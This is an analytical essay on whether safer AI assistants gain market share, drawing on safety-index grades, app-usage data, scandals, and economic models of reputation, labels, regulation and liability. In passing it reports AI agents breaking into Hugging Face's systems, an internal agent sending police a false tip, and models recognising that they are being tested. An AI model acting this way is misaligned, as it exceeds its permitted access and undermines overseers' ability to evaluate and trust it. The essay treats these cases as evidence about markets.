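Visible quality has the best support, at least for technical work, from both user surveys and developers' behaviour. Habit and switching costs are also plausible, because many people try several assistants but rely on one. However, they may simply like that one best, and nobody has measured how large the switching costs are. There is fairly good evidence that defaults increase use, but much less that they create lasting preferences. Strong network effects are the least likely explanation, because they should have pulled users towards the leader, but ChatGPT's share of website visits fell.

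Suppose a company halves how often its assistant helps strangers commit fraud and changes nothing else. The assistant will not write better code or remember more about its users, and phone makers will not earn more by installing it. The change may make the world noticeably safer, but none of these forces will bring the company new users as a result.

Switching costs and defaults can also keep a company ahead after its conduct changes. People who chose an assistant when its maker was careful may stay after the maker cuts its safety team, because they can't see the difference and would lose their saved conversations if they left. Similarly, a company that was careless when it took the lead could become much safer without gaining any users for it.

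## Do safer assistants have more users?

Even if nothing in the market rewards safety as such, the safest assistants could still be the ones with the most users. To find out, we need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on users' opinions. The broadest public one is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the average across domains gave each company's score:

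| Company (assistant) | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI (Grok) | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

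The grades mostly measure how companies behave and what they disclose. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores from tests of the models, and all four are in a domain that counts for a sixth of the total. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still make a very safe assistant.

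Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

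### Grades and market shares

Six of the nine companies also appear in Zou's survey of American users. The table ranks them by primary share and by safety score, and shows the squared difference between the two ranks. Meta and DeepSeek tie for fifth in primary share, so each is ranked 5.5.

| Company | US primary share | Rank by share | Rank by safety | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 58.2% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
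| Google | 25.4% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 7.0% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 1.8% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.6% | 5.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.6% | 5.5 | 6 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If *D* is the sum of the last column and *n* is the number of companies, the formula is:

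ρ = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *D* is 9.5 and *n* is 6, which gives a correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 after a small correction for the tie. The link between safety and market share looks strong, but it is not significant by the usual 5% standard. If we shuffled the safety ranks at random, we would get a correlation of at least 0.72 about 6% of the time, and one at least that strong in either direction about 12% of the time.

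Nearly all the agreement comes from the same three companies being in the top half of both lists. Among those three, the correlation is −0.5, because the safest company has the fewest users. This isn't evidence that users avoid safer assistants either, since half the possible orderings of three companies give −0.5 or lower.

Other measures of usage give different results. Apptopia's figures for daily users of mobile apps in the US in August 2026 put ChatGPT first, followed by Meta AI, Gemini and Claude, with Grok and DeepSeek well behind. These figures have a correlation of 0.60 with the safety scores. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. For these five, the correlation is exactly zero. The Pew survey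 came just before Claude's rapid growth that spring, and it counts occasional use, which favours Meta AI because it is built into WhatsApp.

### Tests of the models themselves

The Index's appendix contains a second measure of safety, the results of four sets of tests on the companies' leading models. HELM Safety covers problems such as social bias and vulnerability to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. AIR-Bench counts how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM includes tests of truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests include one for whether a model lies under pressure. Meta has no results, so only five companies have both test scores and a primary share.

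| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
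| *Correlation of safety with US primary share (first five companies)* | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All four correlations are positive, but with five companies only a perfect match between the rankings would be significant at the 5% level. The correlations are also very sensitive to individual scores. Google's model scored 0.00 on the HELM Safety bias test, which looks more like a technical failure than a real result, and the published average leaves that score out. Including it would lower Google's average to 0.70 and the correlation from 0.82 to 0.40. In AIR-Bench, Google's published average of 0.77 is below all four of its component scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the components are right, Google moves up to third among the five and the correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.80.

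The test scores also don't match the experts' grades. Alibaba's model had the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai's had the best on AIR-Bench, but both companies got a D−. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without having a whistleblower policy or a published plan for severe risks.

MASK, one of the CAIS tests, measures how readily a model lies under pressure, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's model scored 9.9, Anthropic's 17.1 and Google's 53.8, the second worst of the eight. Gemini still has the second-largest primary share in the US. We would expect this if users can't detect the difference, although one company is very little evidence.

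### Why a positive correlation is unsurprising

We would expect some positive correlation between an assistant's safety and its number of users even if no user had ever considered safety when choosing one, partly because revenue from users pays for safety teams. Money isn't enough, though, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic but scored half as high on safety.

More capable models might attract more users and also score higher on safety tests, for example because they better understand dangerous requests. The Center for AI Safety tries to avoid this problem by choosing tests on which larger models do not automatically score higher. The correlation between its scores and market share is in the middle of the four, but five companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of general ability.

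The companies' home countries also affect the correlation. DeepSeek has the lowest safety score of the six and one of the smallest American shares, but Americans may have many reasons to prefer an American product. Without DeepSeek, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.60. Adding Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which Zou's survey did not cover, could make the evidence look stronger. If each has a smaller American share than DeepSeek, the correlation for all nine companies is 0.68, which is close to significant. But this would show only that three foreign companies with low grades have few American users. The same grades would presumably correlate very differently with market shares in China.

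Companies also score higher on the Index for disclosing more. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that says little about it. It sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered have the five highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Answering counts directly towards the score and gives the experts more evidence to credit, and companies with more to report may also be more willing to answer. In 2026, xAI failed to answer for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Large companies with many users face more questions from regulators and journalists, so they probably publish more about safety whether or not their products are safer.

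### Did companies with rising grades gain users?

If people moved towards safer assistants, companies should have gained users when their grades rose and lost users when their grades fell. At first sight, this happened between the Index's last two editions. Meta's grade was the only one to rise, and Apptopia found that Meta AI's share of daily app users in the US grew from 15% in June 2026 to 18% in July.

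The Future of Life Institute lowered its grades for OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The first three lost share or users in the American app market, and there are no comparable figures for Z.ai. ChatGPT's share fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Grok's share began to fall in March, and DeepSeek's app lost more than a third of its daily users between September 2025 and March 2026.

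The timing makes safety an unlikely cause. ChatGPT's share of the app market had been falling since at least the start of 2025, long before OpenAI's grade dropped in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, gives other reasons for Gemini's gains, including a new model and a popular image generator. DeepSeek's share of website visits had also fallen sharply before its grade did. The figures for Meta AI begin too late to show whether it grew between the two editions. Meta AI also had trouble keeping users, since they spent less than half as long in the app each day as ChatGPT's users did.

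Claude gained the most by far, from 1.3% of daily users in December to 16.6% in July, while Anthropic's grade stayed the same. In the July edition, the experts also criticised Anthropic for weakening an earlier pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Claude's usefulness may better explain its growth. When Awan and colleagues asked 45 Claude users in late 2025 why they had adopted it, the highest-rated reasons included that it suited their work, that it gave good answers and that others had recommended it.

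The grades are also too coarse for this test. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 it needed for another C+. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer for the 2026 edition, so a company's grade could change slightly even if the company did not.

### Grok gained users during a scandal

Events allow a sharper test than grades because we can compare usage just before and just after the public learned something about an assistant's safety. At the start of 2026, news broke that Grok would generate sexualised images of real people, including minors, on request. This safety failure was serious and, unlike most, widely reported.

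Grok's share of daily app users in the US rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026). Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also used Apptopia's data but gave a rise from 14% to 17.8%. The two may have counted different sets of apps, but both show a gain of between three and four points. According to Kantrowitz (2026), Grok's downloads surged just as the news broke. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimated 7 million downloads from Apple's App Store in January, which put Grok among its ten most downloaded apps for the first time.

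Grok's share of daily users had already been growing, from about 8% in September to just over 15% in February, an average of about 1.5 points a month. January's gain was roughly twice that. Some people may have downloaded Grok to make such images, and others because they had just heard of it. The images mostly harmed the people in them, so users had less reason to leave.

Grok's growth did not last. Its share slipped to 13.5% in March, and Apptopia found that the number of people using Grok daily in the US fell 28.2% between April and June. The decline could have been a delayed reaction to the scandal, but Grok's users were also trying Claude, a strong new rival. By May, 11.1% of them also used Claude, nearly three times the proportion at the start of the year.

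### The Pentagon dispute

The best-known case of users leaving an assistant on principle came a few weeks later. Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 28, 2026.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, the analytics firm Lee works for. Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that Saturday as the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's daily US downloads doubled in two days and on Monday exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

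These figures show that many people were angry, but not how many stopped using ChatGPT. Lee gives no total for the uninstalls, so even a fourfold increase could be small. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that could be an ordinary weekend dip. Lee also reports that daily users were down only 2% from "the previous week", but the dates she gives compare a Sunday with a Monday, so the day of the week could affect that figure too.

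Apptopia's monthly figures are more useful for judging what lasted. They give each assistant's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the US:

| | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% | not given |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost 3.3 points in March, the month after the announcement. But it had lost about the same in February, and an average of 2.5 points a month since August 2025. If that trend would have continued without the dispute, the dispute accounts for at most about one point of the March loss.

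Claude's growth is harder to dismiss as a continuing trend, since Apptopia reports that its daily users rose 167% in March. But most of the new users don't appear to have abandoned ChatGPT. For every 1,000 daily users of AI assistants in February, there were 1,050 in March. ChatGPT's part of that total fell from about 420 to 406, while Claude's rose from about 40 to 105. Even if ChatGPT's entire net loss had gone to Claude, it would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain, though new ChatGPT users could have hidden some departures.

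Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. According to Apptopia, the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. People who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, but in the three other pairs of apps Apptopia examined, people spent more time in the old app after trying the new one. These time averages leave out anyone who stopped using the old app completely.

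Claude had also been growing before the dispute became front-page news. It rose from 124th in Apple's American app ranking on January 28 to roughly the top 25 by February 22. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising rather than to support for Anthropic's position. But it gave no breakdown, and the timing of the final jump suggests that the dispute helped. Anthropic had also recently released a feature that imports another assistant's memory of its user, which would have made switching easier for anyone already annoyed with OpenAI.

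Claude's downloads peaked in March and were 57% lower by August, but its share of daily users that month was still 14.4%, more than three times its February level. News of the Pentagon dispute may have persuaded people to try Claude, and they may then have stayed because they found it useful. Once Claude reached the top of the App Store, social influence would also have brought in people who knew nothing about the dispute.

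It is unclear how much of this was a reaction to safety. A company's willingness to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons is partly a safety matter, because safety includes the company's conduct. But people could also have objected to surveillance, to the government of the day or to military work of any kind. They could object for any of these reasons without knowing whether ChatGPT or Claude gave more dangerous answers. Experts were less impressed with Anthropic than Claude's new users were. In the AI Safety Index, they praised its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school.

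### ChatGPT kept growing after the July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The break-in was much closer to a pure safety failure than the Pentagon contract, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended. The latest grades do not reflect it, since the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

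There is no sign that users left as a result. EconoTimes reports Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT's worldwide sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, began to rise in July and reached a record in September. According to OpenAI's own figures, which appear in International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in late February, passed 1 billion in August and had about 1.2 billion by November. It therefore seems to have grown faster after the break-in than before it.

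The American app figures are worse for OpenAI, but they are no better evidence that users reacted to the break-in. Apptopia found that every leading app except Meta AI was flat or down in July, including those from companies that were not involved. ChatGPT's daily users had already fallen 1.7% in June.

ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the break-in. The victim was another company, so most users would have noticed no change in their own conversations, and those who read the news may not have connected it with the assistant they used. If one user in a hundred did leave because of it, the loss would not be detectable in these figures, which often change by several percent in a month for other reasons.

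## Can ratings, reputation or expert buyers stand in for users' own judgement?

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a good product can lose its market because buyers cannot recognise it. His main example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are faulty. The same reasoning applies to three imaginary AI assistants that are equally useful and equally common but differ in safety:

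| Assistant | Monthly worth to a user who knew its safety | Monthly cost of providing it |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe | $30 | $24 |
| Fairly safe | $20 | $16 |
| Unsafe | $10 | $8 |

Users who cannot tell the three assistants apart will pay at most their average value, $20. The very safe assistant costs $24 to provide, so its maker withdraws it. The remaining two are worth $15 on average, which is less than the $16 cost of the fairly safe one, so its maker withdraws it too. Only the unsafe assistant is left, though users would have paid the full cost of either safer one if they could have identified it.

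AI companies can also stay in the market and spend less on safety. Much of that spending is a fixed cost, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a million users or a billion, so a large company can afford careful testing even if users pay nothing extra for it. The example also assumes that users value safety. Someone who cares only about their own results would pay no more for an assistant that refuses to help fraudsters, even if they knew exactly how often it refused.

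The spiral can reverse if companies can prove how safe their assistants are. The maker of the very safe assistant would do so first, because it could then charge up to $30. Users would then pay at most $15 for either of the other two, so the maker of the fairly safe one would also prove its safety, and users would infer that the remaining one was unsafe. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, point out that this process often stops partway, because sellers publish flattering results and delay or bury the rest.

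### Reputation works only if failures come to light

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that buyers don't have to recognise quality in advance if they can punish a seller later. A company that earns good profits from its reputation has something to lose by cheating. In a simplified version of the argument, cutting corners on safety does not pay if:

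*h* × *L* × *V* > *k*

Here *V* is the value of the company's future profits, *L* is the fraction it would lose if the public found out, *h* is the chance each month that the public finds out, and *k* is the monthly saving. Suppose *V* is $1 billion and *k* is $5 million. If exposure would ruin the company, a 0.5% chance of exposure per month, or about once in 17 years, is enough to deter it. If exposure would cost it only 2% of its future profits, the chance must be 25% per month, or about once every four months. ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so 2% may not be too low.

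Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that a new seller of good products must sell at a loss until buyers recognise the quality, then recover the losses through higher prices. The longer buyers take to recognise the quality, the higher those prices must be. Buyers may never recognise a credence quality such as safety.

Outsiders also have to trace a failure to the right company. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes two incidents that outsiders could easily have missed. One of Anthropic's internal AI agents tried to fill in American visa applications but left them incomplete. It also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip ended up as spam. Anthropic apparently discovered the incidents only when it searched old logs, and it told the governments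 concerned months after the incidents happened. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any similar incidents immediately.

Such an order makes exposure more likely, but it covers only what the companies themselves find. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually doesn't know whether an AI assistant wrote it, or which one. If the public blames AI in general, careful companies suffer along with careless ones, and market shares may not change.

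### Published grades for restaurants and hospitals

If users can't wait for failures to occur, inspectors could look for problems and publish grades. Los Angeles County did this in 1998, when restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

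*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) undermined the result on illness. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions then fell in other southern counties too, although none of them had changed how they graded restaurants. The paper challenged the health benefit but not the finding about customers, so grades may be able to shift market share without making anyone safer.

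In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published hospital report cards showing death rates after heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. They found that hospitals and surgeons had begun to avoid sicker patients, whose health suffered, and concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

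Turning away very ill patients can lower a surgeon's death rate. Suppose 95 patients each have a 2% risk of dying and five very ill ones each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%, and turning away the five cuts it to 2% without treating anyone better. Published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Supporters of the report cards could cite this fall, but some of it may have come from surgeons turning away risky patients.

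An AI company could improve a safety grade in much the same way. If the grade depended on how often an assistant gave harmful answers about medicines, the company could make it refuse to discuss medicines. The assistant would get a perfect score but would no longer help people who had no doctor to ask. To prevent this, the grade would have to count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful answers. AI models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is harder for a restaurant when an inspector arrives unannounced.

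### Labels influence choices in experiments

The AI Safety Index gives AI companies independent grades, but users don't see them when they open an app. Several recent experiments tested what might happen if they did.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, 330 people made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could hand any decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some people saw labels showing each system's test accuracy, but a third of the bad systems had tested well and so had the same label as the good ones.

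Even this imperfect label helped. When three systems in ten were bad, people who saw it got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than people who saw no label. When six in ten were bad, they got about 0.8 more right. When nine in ten were bad, the gain was too small to be statistically significant, which makes sense because a system with a good label was then still three times as likely to be bad as good. The labels had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but they did affect which system people picked, which could move market share. However, participants learned after every decision whether it was right, whereas users of a real assistant get no such feedback on its safety.

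Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested labels for qualities that are harder to check. She showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light for overall trustworthiness. People trusted products with better labels more, and were more willing to use them and to pay extra for them. Pfeuffer had assigned the labels at random, so they gave no information about the products, but people still relied on them. A label can therefore stand in for users' judgement, but it is only useful if whoever awards it has assessed the product well.

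People rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow one, much as Akerlof's buyers assume average quality. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had found the same with labels for data security and privacy. If labels were voluntary, a company that expected a red one would therefore do better to have none. This advantage might shrink as labels became common. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that a certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it, and that seeing a labelled system made them trust unlabelled ones less. That would push companies to get certified, but it would also hurt a safe newcomer that could not yet afford certification.

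People also seem willing to pay for a strong enough guarantee. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Those who chose a personalised AI bid more on average than the guarantee was worth to them, and the average bid across all participants was close to the theoretical optimum. But no real certificate can guarantee that data will never leak.

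Some labels have had no effect on trust, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). One explanation the paper mentions is that labels stop raising trust once people already trust a product enough. This could matter for ChatGPT and Claude, since about three quarters of each assistant's users already rank it among their three most trusted.

Warnings seem to have weaker effects than certificates. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes an experiment with 2,610 people in which a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners that warned of flattery made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again. A randomly chosen person who had seen no banner would be keener to return than one who had seen a flattery warning about 54% of the time. But everyone in the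 experiment used the same chatbot. If a warning appeared on only one of several similar assistants, even a small effect could add up as people repeatedly reconsidered their choice.

A more direct test would have people choose between real brands with different safety grades. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment in which about 5,000 American adults choose between hypothetical assistants. The features they list are provider type, performance, access and price, so the experiment will probably not show how much people value a safety grade.

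### Expert buyers choose for other people

An employer can afford tests that no single user would pay for. Suppose a thorough comparison of assistants costs $200,000 and prevents $20 worth of harm per worker each year. A company with more than 10,000 workers would recover the cost within a year, while an individual would spend $200,000 to save $20 a year.

But employers have most reason to test for harms they would bear themselves. A bank might check where an assistant stores confidential documents and how often it gets regulations wrong. It has much less reason to check whether the assistant would help a stranger write malware. There is little good evidence on how much either kind of safety affects what businesses buy. Expert buyers may even object to a safeguard, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

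When employers and phone makers do test for safety, copying can spread the benefit to other users. An earlier calculation showed that a product takes the whole market if more than one buyer in nine always chooses it and each of the others asks three random users and follows the majority. Suppose employers and phone makers choose for 12% of users and all pick the safest assistant. The other 88% eventually use it too, without knowing why it is popular. But if the 12% all get the assistant whose maker pays most for default placement, that assistant takes the market in the same way.

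The calculation assumes that the expert buyers agree, and it leaves out any difference in usefulness that ordinary users notice, such as extra refusals. Copying also spreads the choice of brand but not the contract terms that came with it. An employer may have approved a business plan with strict limits on data use, but a worker who recommends the same assistant to a friend is probably recommending the free version.

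### Users who watch the regulator

If neither users nor employers can judge safety well, they could rely on a regulator, but then they need a way to know whether the regulator does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with users who choose whether to adopt AI, developers who choose whether to build it safely, and regulators who choose whether to enforce safety rules. Everyone tends to copy the most successful members of their own group.

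In the paper's main numerical example, a user gains 4 from safe AI. A developer earns 4 from each user who adopts its product, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it being unsafe. If *x* is the share of users who adopt AI and *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, safety pays for developers when:

1.5 × *x* × *z* > 0.5

So *x* × *z* must be more than a third, which means that if everyone uses AI, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules. In the basic model none of them do, because a regulator receives funding of 4 whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything, and enforcement costs 0.5. Developers therefore stop paying for safety. Users all adopt AI anyway if even unsafe AI is worth something to them, and otherwise none of them do.

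Alalawi and colleagues then consider discerning users, who adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. If a fraction *f* of users are discerning, a lax regulator loses 4 × *f* in funding. When all developers are safe, a regulator gains by enforcing if 4 × *f* is more than the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, just over one user in eight needs to be discerning. At a cost of 5, even having only discerning users isn't enough, because they can withhold at most 4. Likewise, in the simulations, discerning users led to safe AI when enforcement was cheap, but did not reliably do so when it was expensive.

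These users don't need to understand AI, but they do need to know whether the regulator is any good, and the model assumes they know this. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that public institutions should help people, and especially large companies that serve many other users, form reliable opinions of regulators. Those companies are hubs, so their opinions would have much more influence than a single user's.

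The model includes only harm to users. An unsafe assistant that mainly harms other people is still worth using, so users have little reason to care about the regulator's reputation. Users in the model also cannot choose between rival AI products, so it can predict when developers will be safe but not which will have the most users. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a related model in which trusting a company means checking on it less often. The paper finds that if users trust completely and stop checking, companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

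### Paying regulators to be thorough

Governments could also reward regulators directly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) leaves users out and studies a market in which each AI company must submit to a government-licensed private regulator. A thorough regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be.

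Paying regulators a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company does not keep companies safe. Companies that face a thorough regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1, while a careless regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore become careless, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty would not solve this, because a thorough regulator would still have nobody to catch.

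Bova and colleagues propose that the government instead pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. A thorough regulator then ends up with 0.2, and a careless one with nothing. If careless regulators catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. In their simulations, many regulators became thorough and companies took fewer risks. In one set of simulations, a detection rate of about 60% worked best, and higher rates made companies cautious even where moving faster would have been better for society.

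The government can take the money back only if it later learns which companies were unsafe. It could learn this by detecting unsafe AI itself or from failures that become public. Without either, it can't judge safety much better than users can.

### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability gives a company a reason to be safe even if no customer or regulator can judge its safety. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. In many places, tiger owners are already strictly liable for injuries their animals cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to show that the company took too little care, which outsiders find hard to judge. Strict liability removes that requirement, though the victim must still show who caused the harm. Kahn reported in October 2026 that strict liability was gaining a lot of support.

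Liability could also affect market share, because it turns some of the hidden difference in safety into a difference in price. Suppose making an assistant safe costs $2 per user each month and prevents $5 of harm to other people. Without liability, the unsafe assistant can be $2 cheaper. If its maker has to pay for all the harm, the safe assistant can be $3 cheaper, and people will choose it even if they have never thought about safety.

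The effect of strict liability depends on how much of the harm courts can trace. If they trace 40% of it, the unsafe company pays $2 per user in damages, which only brings its costs level with the safe company's. If they trace less, the unsafe assistant is still cheaper. Strict liability would therefore work better for a leak of medical records from one company's servers than for millions of slightly bad answers. It would also work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

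Kahn gives three other objections: strict liability might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The second makes sense because someone who gives a model away cannot control how others use it and earns nothing from them to cover the damages. The third is plausible if an AI company must pay for harm caused by products that other firms build on its model. It might then build those products itself, which would give it more control over safety but leave users with fewer companies to choose from.
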